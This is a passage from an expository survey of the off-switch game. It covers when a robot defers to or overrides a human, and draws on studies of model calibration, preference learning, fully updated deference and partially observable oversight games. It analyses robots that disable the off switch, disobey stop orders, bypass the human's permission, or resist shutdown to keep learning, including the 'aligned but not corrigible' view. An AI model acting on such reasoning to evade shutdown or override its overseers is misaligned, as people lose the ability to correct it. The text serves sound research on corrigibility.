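There is usually no good reason to expect a robot's belief to follow a bell curve. Wängberg and colleagues allow any belief and show that the robot needs only five numbers. If the human is rational, three are enough: p₊, the probability that the action is good (with p₋ = 1 − p₊), and e₊ and e₋, the action's average values when it is good and when it is bad. If she makes mistakes, the robot also needs r₊, the probability that she permits a good action, and r₋, the probability that she stops a bad one.

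They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, so in the model she makes her mistakes on purpose. This is only a mathematical device, but it lets them apply standard game theory to a person who isn't rational.

Acting is worth p₊e₊ + p₋e₋. To find the value of deferring, note that the action goes ahead in two cases, when it is good and she recognises this, and when it is bad and she misses it. So deferring is worth

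p₊r₊e₊ + p₋(1 − r₋)e₋

The theorem as printed in their paper has r₋ in the last term instead of 1 − r₋, which would make a human look *worse* the more bad actions she caught. Their proof has the right version. A related slip affects their condition for preferring to act, which as printed can never hold. The correct condition is

p₊(1 − r₊)e₊ + p₋r₋e₋ > 0

This says that the good actions she would wrongly stop are worth more in total than the losses she would rightly prevent.

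The results change considerably if the owner can make errors at different rates on good and bad prunings. Suppose the rose robot's owner is overcautious and stops every bad pruning but also 20% of the good ones. Deferring to her avoids an expected loss of 1 but forgoes an expected gain of 1.8, so the robot acts without asking. A more easygoing owner permits every good pruning but misses half of the bad ones. Deferring to her avoids an expected loss of 0.5 and forgoes no gain, so the robot defers. An owner who wants a robot to obey her stop orders should therefore avoid giving them needlessly, for instance at every odd noise, because that gives the robot a reason to ignore her.

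The five-number formula uses one error rate for all good actions and another for all bad ones, regardless of the stakes. A noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake, so the formula exaggerates the harm her mistakes do. With μ, σ and τ all equal to 1, she permits about 84% of good actions and stops about 68% of bad ones. Using those figures for r₊ and r₋ gives a Δ of −0.11, but the true value is −0.02.

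We can correct this by weighting each of her decisions by what is at stake. Her accuracy then rises to about 92% for good actions and 79% for bad ones, and the formula gives the correct value, −0.02. Anyone who estimates h from a record of human decisions should weight them this way. Otherwise a reviewer who is careless only about trivial matters will look less reliable than she is, and the robot will override her too readily.

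### The cost of artificial doubt

Giving a robot more doubt than its evidence warrants may make it defer more, but it also leaves the robot's confidence miscalibrated. Miscalibration causes problems whether the confidence is too high or too low.

Suppose a robot does easy and hard garden jobs equally often. Each job is worth +10 if it is good for the owner and −10 if it isn't. The owner judges correctly 90% of the time, while the robot judges correctly for 95% of the easy jobs and 80% of the hard ones.

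| | Easy jobs (right 95% of the time) | Hard jobs (right 80% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated robot | acts: 9 | defers: 7 | 8 |
| Robot that is 95% sure of everything | acts: 9 | acts: 6 | 7.5 |
| Robot that is 80% sure of everything | defers: 8.5 | defers: 7 | 7.75 |

The calibrated robot does best. It is highly confident about the easy jobs and would override the human on them, which leaves her better off on average. The overconfident robot also overrides her on the hard jobs, where her judgement is better than its own. The underconfident robot always defers, so it lets her mistakes spoil some easy jobs.

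Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger calculation. In their model, a designer has market research on what customers want, and a robot gets one noisy signal about its own customer. The designer can make the robot more doubtful by telling it that the signal is noisier than it is. The robot's incentive to defer keeps growing with its doubt, but its value to the customer peaks when it is as doubtful as correct Bayesian updating would make it, and falls after that. Thorstad would count this loss as part of a "safety tax", the performance that designers give up to get good shutdown behaviour.

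A robot with only one possible action and a rational human would lose no value from extra doubt, since deferring is always its best move. But a robot with several possible actions must also choose which one to propose. Suppose there are three jobs, one with a 90% chance of being good for the human and two with a 30% chance each. If the robot uses its evidence, it proposes the best job, which is worth 9 with a rational human. If it doubts its evidence so much that it ignores it, it picks a job at random, which is worth 5 on average. With ten jobs, nine of them at 30%, the average falls to 3.6. In the paper's calculations too, a robot with more options loses more value for the same increase in its incentive to defer.

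Neth thinks this undermines the original appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want because the robot would defer anyway. But if people err, the robot defers only if its starting probabilities are sensible, and those may be just as hard to write down. In one of Neth's examples, taken from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is quite sure that people would accept this, so it doesn't ask.

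The objection is a good one, but the example requires more than ordinary overconfidence. If the robot is 99.9% sure and recognises that the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, G/L is about 1, and it defers to anyone whose judgement is noticeably better than a coin flip. To go ahead without asking, it must be even more certain or badly underestimate how much people would mind. Either mistake is possible, and nobody can correct it afterwards if the change is permanent. Designers are better placed with small, frequent actions, because they can compare the robot's probabilities with the outcomes.

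### How well calibrated are current systems?

Several experiments have made that comparison for AI models, though mostly for success at a task rather than whether an action was good for the user. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each model examine finished solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks and estimate the chance that each solution worked. The solutions came from an agent built on the same model.

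| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before seeing any solution, Gemini estimated the chance of success at 99% on average. At equal stakes, a robot that confident would obey a stop order only from someone who was right at least 99% of the time. With a true success rate of 22%, it would do better to shut itself off than act on its own judgement.

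Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether or not the solution worked. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates did much better, cutting the average gap between estimates and results (measured in groups of similar estimates) from 42 percentage points to 1. But the model could barely tell working solutions from broken ones. It gave a randomly chosen working solution a higher estimate than a randomly chosen broken one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After rescaling, most estimates would therefore be roughly 35%, which is well calibrated but gives a robot very little basis for deferring on some actions and not on others.

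The mathematical forecasts in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) were also far too high, but they were more informative. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 suitable problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%). Still, it had given a solved problem a higher estimate than an unsolved one 71% of the time. It solved 3 of the 8 problems it had given estimates between 80% and 89%, compared with 2 of the 42 it had given estimates below 60%.

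Whether the robot should defer depends on the size of the probability, so a good ranking isn't enough. A robot that estimates 82% when the true figure is 38% will override people it should obey. But a designer with a record like this one can correct the numbers and keep the ranking. The correction may not carry over to other kinds of problem, and Khaitan and colleagues had no estimates below 50% to check because the model had chosen the problems itself.

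Models are much better calibrated on ordinary questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 points for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap. It is risky to assume that a model with a 7-point gap on exam-style questions is equally well calibrated about what its user wants.

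A designer who wants more caution can also leave the probabilities alone and change the losses. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot whose operator fills in a table of losses. The robot uses a language model's answers to estimate the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then carries out the instruction, asks about it or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The table includes a penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists might persuade the robot to go ahead.

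In the two-outcome game, doubling l has the same effect on the threshold as halving the odds that the action is good. An operator who exaggerates the losses therefore loses as much value as one who exaggerates the doubt. The practical advantage of keeping losses and probabilities separate is that each number measures one thing. Engineers can test the probabilities against results, and the people who would bear the losses can say whether the figures in the table are right.

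## Simulating a robot that learns what the human wants

The examples so far set the robot's confidence by hand, at 90% for the roses and 80% or 99% for the pear tree. A working robot would have to form its belief from data, such as the choices its owner has made or the orders she has given. Benavoli and colleagues simulate a robot that learns from a batch of comparisons and then decides once whether to defer. Milli and colleagues simulate one that receives a series of orders and can disobey any of them.

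### Learning from comparisons

In the running example of Benavoli and colleagues, a human wants to cook a good risotto and varies only the amount of butter, which can be anything from 1 to 9. She can't write her taste in butter down as a formula, so she sends the robot eight comparisons. For example, she prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 3.5 to 8.5 and 4.5 to 7.5. She has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to get her the risotto she likes best.

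The robot starts with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves rather than single numbers. At first it allows a wide range of smooth curves of taste against butter, and each comparison makes the curves that conflict with it less likely. After eight comparisons, the curves that remain likely have a peak near 7 and a sharp drop just above it. The robot still has to guess about an amount like 2.5, which she hasn't compared with anything. After thirty comparisons, its estimates are much less uncertain.

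Comparisons show which of two amounts the human prefers but not by how much, so any curve that ranks the amounts in the same order fits equally well. The threshold for deferring depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss, so the robot has to infer them from its starting assumptions and from how often she contradicts herself.

She contradicts herself because she perceives each dish with a random error. If that error has a spread of 1, she picks a dish that is better by 1 about 76% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 98% of the time. (The formula for this in the risotto paper lacks a factor of √2, which the longer successor, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, puts back.)

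### When the robot lets her choose

After learning from the comparisons, the robot has a new recipe. It can cook this recipe at once, do nothing and leave the human with the best recipe she already knows, or let her decide.

As before, only the difference between the two options matters. Write m for the robot's best estimate of how much better the new recipe is, and v for the variance of that estimate. The incentive to defer is then the formula from the normal case, with m in place of μ and √v in place of σ. The variance of a difference is

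v = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old)

The covariance is large when the recipes are similar, because a robot that learns smooth curves expects similar recipes to taste similar.

Suppose the robot's estimate for each recipe has a variance of 1, the new recipe looks better by 0.5, and she perceives each dish with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the recipes are so different that the estimates are uncorrelated, v is 2 and Δ is about +0.19, so the robot asks. If the recipes differ only by a spoonful of butter and the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, v is 0.2 and Δ is about −0.13, so the robot makes the change without asking, even though it is just as unsure how good each recipe is.

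Benavoli and colleagues prove a proposition with four cases.

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot has some uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | deferring ties with the better of the other two moves | deferring is always optimal |
| Noisy human | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the numbers, as in the butter example |

The top row repeats the theorem of the off-switch game for a belief that comes from data.

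In the bottom left case, suppose the robot's single estimate is that the new recipe is worth 3 and the old one 2. It expects her to pick the new one 76% of the time, so deferring is worth 2.76, less than the 3 it would get from cooking the new recipe. As before, a robot with no doubt can only do worse by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

This calculation does not depend on the estimate being correct. A robot that has learned the wrong curve, and has no measure of how wrong it might be, will refuse to defer for the same reason. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that nobody should build a robot that learns what the human wants on a model that outputs a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network.

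### A thousand simulated humans

To test this, the simulation drew 1,000 taste curves at random, one for each simulated human, and generated 30 noisy comparisons from each. It then computed the robot's best move with each of four methods for turning the comparisons into a belief.

| Method | What the robot keeps | Does it defer? |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | the one most probable curve | never |
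| Laplace approximation | that curve, with a normal spread around it | yes |
| Expectation propagation | a normal distribution with a better-matched mean and spread | yes |
| Skewed Gaussian process | the full lopsided distribution, by random sampling | yes, and closest to the optimal decisions |

Three of the four robots kept some uncertainty, and they deferred at similar rates. The fourth never deferred. It saw the same comparisons as the others but discarded the information about how far off it might be.

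The proposition guarantees the zero in the first row for any noisy human. The more useful finding is that faster approximations did nearly as well as computing the robot's belief exactly. The exact computation is the slow part of the robot's work, so a designer who can't run it can still get most of the benefit.

The experiment favored the robot by drawing the simulated humans' tastes from a Gaussian process, which is also what the robot assumes. Benavoli and colleagues say that shared knowledge of the starting distribution is unlikely in practice, and they leave the effect of a different one to later work. They also counted decisions and didn't measure how good the humans' meals were, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse off the humans were when the single-estimate robot didn't ask them.

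### Choices between things she can't compare

Companies that train chatbots collect data in much the same way. They show a person two answers, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choice. The person usually has to pick one. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, this requirement can make a perfectly rational person's choices look noisy.

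Suppose the cook cares about taste and lightness but has no fixed way of trading one for the other. When forced to choose, she gives each about half the weight, but the exact weight varies between occasions with a spread of 0.1. If one recipe beats another by 4 on taste and loses by 3 on lightness, it is better by 0.5 on average, but she picks it only about 76% of the time. A recipe that is better by 0.5 on both taste and lightness has the same average lead, and she picks it every time.

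A robot that assumes the human has one taste curve will attribute her inconsistency to error. If it also keeps only a single estimate, it will never defer to her, even though she has made no mistakes. The paper's remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the two options, and to have the robot learn a separate curve for each thing she cares about. Deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives, as in the simple case. The robot also has more to learn, so it should ask more often.

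The same paper considers how the robot should choose which recipe to propose. It could propose the one with the largest expected improvement over the cook's current recipe, or the one she is most likely to accept. For example, a safe recipe might have a 95% chance of being better by 1 and a 5% chance of being worse by 1, while a bold one is equally likely to be better or worse by 10. If the cook is rational and can refuse, the expected improvement is 0.95 for the safe recipe and 5 for the bold one, but she is much more likely to accept the safe one. The paper calls the second rule "corporate" because it leads to many rounds of messages, which earn more for companies that charge by use. With either rule, an uncertain robot generally needs several rounds to find the best recipe, and it becomes less uncertain with each one.

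### Learning from orders

In the model of Milli and colleagues, a human gives the robot an order before every action. Each action has a list of features, such as how long it takes or how much noise it makes. The human gives each feature a weight that never changes, and an action's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Only she knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. The available actions change from round to round, and nothing the robot does in one round affects the next.

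The human is noisily rational, which means that the probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(reward/β). With β = 2, she orders an action about 4.5 times as often as one whose reward is 3 lower.

The study tracks the robot's *obedience*, which is the probability that it follows the human's order, and its *autonomy advantage*, A, which is how much more reward the robot's own choice is expected to bring than following the order would. A robot that always obeys has A = 0, so it must sometimes disobey to get a positive A.

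A smaller example shows how the two change over time. Each day, a robot can either weed the flowers or water the vegetables. One job is always worth 10 to its owner and the other is always worth nothing, but the robot starts with no idea which is which. The owner sometimes orders the wrong one by mistake. The robot's best policy is to do whichever job she has ordered more often so far, counting today's order.

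| Day | A, owner right 80% of the time | Obedience | A, owner right 60% of the time | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 84% | 0.48 | 76% |
| 11 | 1.88 | 80% | 1.54 | 65% |
| 51 | 2.00 | 80% | 3.3 | 60% |
| Eventually | 2 | 80% | 4 | 60% |

On day 1 the robot obeys because its owner's order is its only evidence of what she wants. On day 3 it will water the vegetables against her order if she told it to water them on both earlier days. Eventually it knows which job she wants done and ignores every mistaken order. The owner who is right 60% of the time can gain more from such a robot because she makes more mistakes for it to correct. But her orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants, so on day 11 she still gains less than the more reliable owner.

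Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In their first theorem, they show that the best robot averages the weights over its belief and picks the best action for that average, which is enough because rewards are weighted sums. For this robot, A is never negative in any round, because the robot can always obey and disobeys an order only when it expects to gain.

The second theorem covers less sophisticated robots, as long as their estimates of the weights approach the truth. Such a robot's A approaches its largest possible value, which is the average gap between the best action and the one the owner orders. Its obedience approaches the probability that the owner's order is the best one available, which is 80% for the more reliable owner in the table.

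By the third theorem, the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. The "only if" part follows from the second theorem. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that keeps learning will eventually recognise some of them.

The main simulation has 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, with weights and features drawn at random from normal distributions. The robot acts on a single best estimate of the weights. As it received more orders, A rose to its maximum, while obedience fell until the robot followed only the orders that were best. When the human was noisier, A took longer to reach its maximum, but that maximum was higher.

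### Single estimates and the first order

Milli and colleagues prove in their fourth theorem that, on the human's first order, a robot with a single best estimate of her weights is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of them. This seems to conflict with the risotto experiment, where the robot that kept a single best estimate never deferred.

Their robot uses the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, meaning the weights that would make her orders most probable. After one order, these are weights for which that order is the best action, so the robot carries it out. The exception is an order that no weights could make best. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights add up to a positive number, the last action is best, and if they add up to a negative number, the first is. The middle one never beats both, so the robot won't follow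 an order to do it. (The theorem also needs a cap on the size of the weights, because larger weights always make the order a little more probable and the estimate would otherwise grow for ever.)

A robot that weighs the human's order together with its starting belief may disobey the first order. The rose robot was 90% sure that pruning was good, so it overrode an owner who is right 80% of the time. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its starting belief. The owner is more likely to say "stop" if pruning is bad, so this robot concludes that pruning is bad and obeys.

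The two studies reach different results because they measure different decisions. In Milli's model, the robot has already received the order and fits its estimate to that order. In the risotto model, the robot has to decide before the human says anything about the new recipe. It treats its existing estimate as certain, so it expects her decision to be either what it would have done anyway or a mistake.

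One robot can do both. Suppose the rose robot starts with no opinion on whether the roses need pruning, and then a neighbour who is right 70% of the time says they do. As before, pruning is worth +10 or −10, and the owner is right 80% of the time.

| Robot | Before she speaks | After she says stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full belief (70% good) | acting is worth 4 and deferring 5, so it leaves her the switch | pruning is 37% likely to be good, so it obeys |
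| Keeps only the best estimate ("good") | acting is worth 10 and deferring 8, so it disables the switch | "bad" now fits the evidence better, so it obeys |

In the plain off-switch game, a robot that would obey an order also had no reason to prevent the order. That holds for a robot that updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but the robot in the second row replaces one certainty with another. It obeys orders but disables the switch when it can, so a designer who tested only whether it obeys would find nothing wrong with it.

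After fifty orders, even the maximum-likelihood robot will often disregard the latest one, because it is only a small part of the evidence. Milli and colleagues still consider the robot's early obedience an advantage, since a new robot is the most likely to be wrong about its owner. They also find that maximum-likelihood estimation performs better when the robot misjudges how noisy her orders are.

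### When there is nothing left to learn

In both studies, the robot defers or obeys because the human knows something that it doesn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has objected that such a robot has no more reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can about what they want. This objection to the assistance-game approach of Russell's group at Berkeley is called the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

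In the example, an AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch, which suggests that blue was wrong. Giving people exactly what they want is worth 1. The AI expects to get 0.5 if it guesses between the two remaining options, and it gets 0.5 if it makes half of each. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves, which is the best choice if the AI expects the result to be worth more than 0.5. With a million possibilities instead of two, a guess will almost certainly be wrong, and shutdown looks good even if people are quite bad at getting what they want.

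But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two things people want, and then make it. That is worth 1, so it is better than shutdown unless people would do just as well without the AI. The AI can foresee this while it is still unsure what people want, so it has a reason to protect itself now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the off-switch game already has this problem if the robot has another source of information. The objection goes further because that source can be the human herself, since the robot can learn by watching and questioning her without letting her decide whether it shuts down.

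This can happen even while the robot is still uncertain. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that doubt makes a robot cautious only if it expects to learn something. If the rose robot is only 60% sure that pruning is good but expects no further evidence, not even from its owner's reaction, it prunes.

### Deference in the simulations

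The simulations support the claim that a robot defers less as it learns. In Milli's simulation, obedience falls as the orders accumulate. All the robots in the risotto experiment learned from 30 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how deference changes with learning, but the formula behind it implies that deference can fall. For example, suppose a robot's best guess stays at +1 while its uncertainty, which starts with a spread of 4, shrinks. If each observation has an error of spread 3 and the human's noise has a spread of 1, the robot defers for the first seven observations and stops at the eighth.

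Neither simulation tests whether a robot would protect itself early to keep learning. The risotto robot makes only one decision, so it has no future to protect. In Milli's model, nobody can switch the robot off, and its actions don't affect the next round. That robot also learns only from the human's orders, so preventing her from giving them would end its learning.

In Milli's simulation, obedience levels off at the rate at which the human's orders are best, rather than falling to zero. By then, every act of disobedience gets her something better than she asked for. Full updating works well here because the robot has the right list of features and the right model of how she errs, so its estimate approaches her true weights. A robot without the right features and error model could become equally sure of something false.

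### Replies to the argument

Russell's main reply is that the paperclip example assumes such a mistake. An AI that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips or staples must have started by giving everything else they might want a probability of zero. A sensible starting belief would give the truth some probability, and the AI would then move towards it as it saw more evidence. He adds that the AI's goal needn't be exactly right. If a slightly wrong goal still gets people 99.9% of what the right one would have, they are probably much better off than they would be without the AI. Another comment in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes a similar point about a household robot, which doesn't have to find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

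Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to state a learning rule that would get an AI close to human values. He expects that an AI using any rule people can currently write down would run out of useful evidence while its average estimate of those values was still far off, and that acting on this estimate would be disastrous. Russell objects that a rule for learning values is still progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule would be much simpler than a full list of human values, but denies that it would make the AI any easier to shut down.

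The 2022 article doesn't say which side is right, but it says the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. It also says that the argument applies even to a goal that is only 0.1% different from the true one. Russell's 0.1% instead measures how much people lose when the AI pursues the wrong goal, and a goal that is nearly right as a description can still lead to a large loss. A gardening robot might learn 99 of the 100 things its owner cares about and miss the pear tree. It would then cut down the tree for the smallest gain in anything else. In Milli's simulations, robots whose models leave out some of the relevant features can do worse than robots that always obey. So Russell's conclusion follows if the loss is small, but a nearly correct goal doesn't guarantee a small loss.

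Russell's other reply is that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. The robot can propose to stay on and learn, and let the human refuse. If staying on is certain to be harmless, there is no problem. If it might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot should have an incentive to let the human decide.

The robot has reason to ask a rational human before staying on, but it may not have reason to ask one who makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that staying on is worth 7 to the human and a 1% chance that it is worth −20. Staying on without permission then has an expected value of 6.73. Asking a rational human has an expected value of 6.93, so the robot asks. Asking a human who is right 90% of the time has an expected value of only 6.22, because she would probably switch the robot off by mistake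 more often than for a good reason. She would have to be right about 97% of the time for asking to be worth as much as staying on without permission.

Some people accept the argument and don't mind the conclusion. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* has other objections to the approach, but says that if those were resolved, it would be fine for the AI to maximise expected utility under its belief, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. The AI would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would pursue the right goal but wouldn't accept correction. Yudkowsky grants that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI like this, but he worries that if the programmers left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

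That worry seems right, and it limits how much a designer can rely on the robot's doubt. People want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake, and they may have made one in how the robot learns. Carey therefore suggests looking for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module is correct, so that compliance doesn't depend on the robot's whole starting belief.

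A fully updated robot might still comply if people care about being obeyed. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it has tried to evade an order. Suppose the rose robot is certain that pruning is worth +10 to its owner, but has also learned that being overridden is worth −15 to her. It then obeys when she says stop, even though it is sure she is wrong about the roses. If it were equally sure that some other action was worth +1,000 to her, and she minded being overridden no more than before, it would go ahead despite her order. The robot would therefore still override her when the stakes are high, which is when a mistake would do the most damage.

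## Giving the robot or the human private information

In the off-switch game, only the human has *private information*, or facts hidden from the other player. The pear tree's owner knows what the tree means to her, and the robot can only guess. But a robot that has climbed the tree may know that the trunk is rotten, which she can't see from the ground. If she tells the robot to stop, she might have decided differently had she known about the rot.

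Garber and colleagues study this with the *partially observable off-switch game*. The robot can still act, defer or shut itself off, and both players still share one payoff, but each now sees only part of the situation. Earlier, a rational human permitted an action exactly when it was good for her. Here she can't always tell whether it is, so a rational human makes the best choice given what she knows. Both players know the rules, the payoffs and the starting probabilities. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of plans, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

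### Deleting files with half the facts

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job, either old-style or new-style, and only the robot knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unused is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
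|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

New-style code crashes the old system. Old-style code merely fails on the new one.

Suppose the robot always asks before running the code. On the old system, the human expects the code to be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new system, she expects +2, so she permits it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the robot runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The human gives the same answers as before, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest the two can achieve. The table gives the expected payoff of each of the robot's nine plans if the human responds as well as she can.

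| | Runs new-style code | Asks about new-style code | Shuts itself off if the code is new-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs old-style code | 0.5 | **1.75** | 0.5 |
| Asks about old-style code | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Shuts itself off if the code is old-style | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The robot doesn't ask about old-style code because the human's answers would be wrong on both systems. She would refuse it on the old system, where it gains 3, and permit it on the new system, where it loses 1. She can't tell old-style code from new-style code, so she gives the answers that are right for new-style code, which has more at stake. In the earlier notation, the incentive to defer, Δ, is 2.5 when the code is new-style and −1.5 when it is old-style.

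A robot that shares the human's goal may therefore bypass her even though she is perfectly rational. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, where the theorem shows that Δ can't be negative with a rational human. The result also doesn't depend on finely chosen numbers. With the other payoffs unchanged, running old-style code without asking is best whenever that code gains more than 1 on the old system.

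### When one side knows everything the other knows

If the human knows everything the robot knows about the situation, the robot can always defer without loss. If the robot knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. In both limiting cases, the better-informed player can bring about whatever the two could have achieved together.

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues extend the game's result to cases where the human doesn't know everything. If she has also climbed the pear tree, for example, she and the robot may both not know the state of the roots, but the robot still loses nothing by leaving the decision to her.

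A robot that knows everything its owner knows, including what she wants, is in the same position as the fully updated robot of the previous section. Garber and colleagues make the weaker claim that powerful real-world AI systems could observe more of a situation than people do, because they may have more sensors and compute faster.

Designers cannot reliably make the robot defer more by telling the human more or the robot less, although these limits suggest that they could.

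### How better information can reduce deference

In a variant of the file example, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it starts with 2, she permits it. The robot asks about both types of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

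Now she gets to see the full version number. She should always permit the code on version 2.0, which leaves four possible plans.

| On the older versions, she permits the code on | The robot's best response | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither | asks about both types | 1 |
| 1.0 only | asks about A, runs B unasked | 5/6 |
| 1.1 only | runs A unasked, asks about B | 4/3 |
| both | asks about both types | 1/2 |

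The human's best plan is to permit the code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. This is right for type B, where the stakes are higher, but wrong for type A on both older versions, so the robot runs type A without asking. She is now better informed and better off, but the robot asks her only half as often. The robot would still ask less after she learned more if the loss of 2 in the table were anything between 1 and 4.

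Giving the robot less information can have the same effect. In the full version of their paper, Garber and colleagues describe a robot that fixes bugs for a programmer but sometimes adds new ones. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the six combinations are again equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

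A robot that can count the bugs asks the human when there are few or some, and goes ahead when there are many, since fixing many bugs helps anyone. Its expected payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. A robot that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. Over the four combinations with some or many bugs, going ahead brings a total payoff of 8 and asking brings 7, because an expert would refuse help even with many bugs. So this robot asks only when there are few bugs, which is a third of cases instead of two thirds, and its expected payoff falls to 5/3.

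This happens because the players' information limits which sets of situations in a table they can pick for the action to go ahead. For each column, the robot can choose the whole column, none of it, or the rows the human permits. But she can't see the column, so she has to permit the same rows in every column that the robot asks about. This rules out many selections. In the three-version example, once she sees the full number, the best selection the players can make is everything except the −5. They couldn't make that selection when she saw only the first digit.

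New information gives the human and the robot more strategies to choose from and removes none, so their best available payoff can't fall. But the new best strategy may have the robot ask the human more often or less often. Garber and colleagues derive the payoff result from a 2010 theorem by the economists Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which covers changes that sharpen or blur each player's view separately. It doesn't cover pooling what the players see, which can raise the payoff even when they know less in total. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and an action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one coin and the robot sees the other, their best average payoff is 3/4. If the human learns only whether the coins differ and the robot learns nothing, they get 1, because the human knows the one fact that determines the action's value, even though neither player knows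 how either coin landed.

### What a question tells the human

If the human knows the robot's plan, she learns something from being asked. In the original file example, the robot asks only about new-style code, so she can tell from the question which code it has. This information doesn't change her answers in that example, but in other cases it changes which answer is right.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth +430 to the human operator. If a bracket has partly collapsed, the stack will probably topple, and the grab is worth −840 on average. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator can't see it from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the grab's expected value to her is 0.7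 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

Suppose the robot can only ask for permission and can't say why. If it asks before every grab, the human learns nothing about the shelf from the question, so she says yes and expects 49, the same as with a robot that never asks. If it asks only when it has found damage, and she knows this, she refuses whenever it asks. She then gets 430 from sound shelves and 0 from damaged ones, an average of 301. These figures assume that asking doesn't itself lower her payoff. Requiring a robot to ask before every action can therefore make its questions useless.

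She should refuse once she puts the chance of damage above 34%, only slightly more than the 30% she started with. So she doesn't need to trust the signal completely. She only needs to think that the robot is about 1.2 times as likely to ask when the shelf is damaged as when it is sound.

But if the operator treats every question as routine, she will say yes even when the robot has found damage. Since her answer would be the same either way and Tong's model penalizes asking, the robot makes the grab without asking, though it knows the shelf will probably collapse. The robot could prevent this accident by shutting itself off, which the off-switch game allows but Tong's model does not. But Tong's robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator being the kind for whom even the risky grab does no net harm, and shutting itself off could deprive that operator of something she wants. An informative question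 lets each kind of operator decide for herself.

Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which an AI chooses whether to act or ask and a human chooses whether to trust it or check. Neither side has private information in that game, so the AI can't reveal anything by asking.

### Letting them exchange messages

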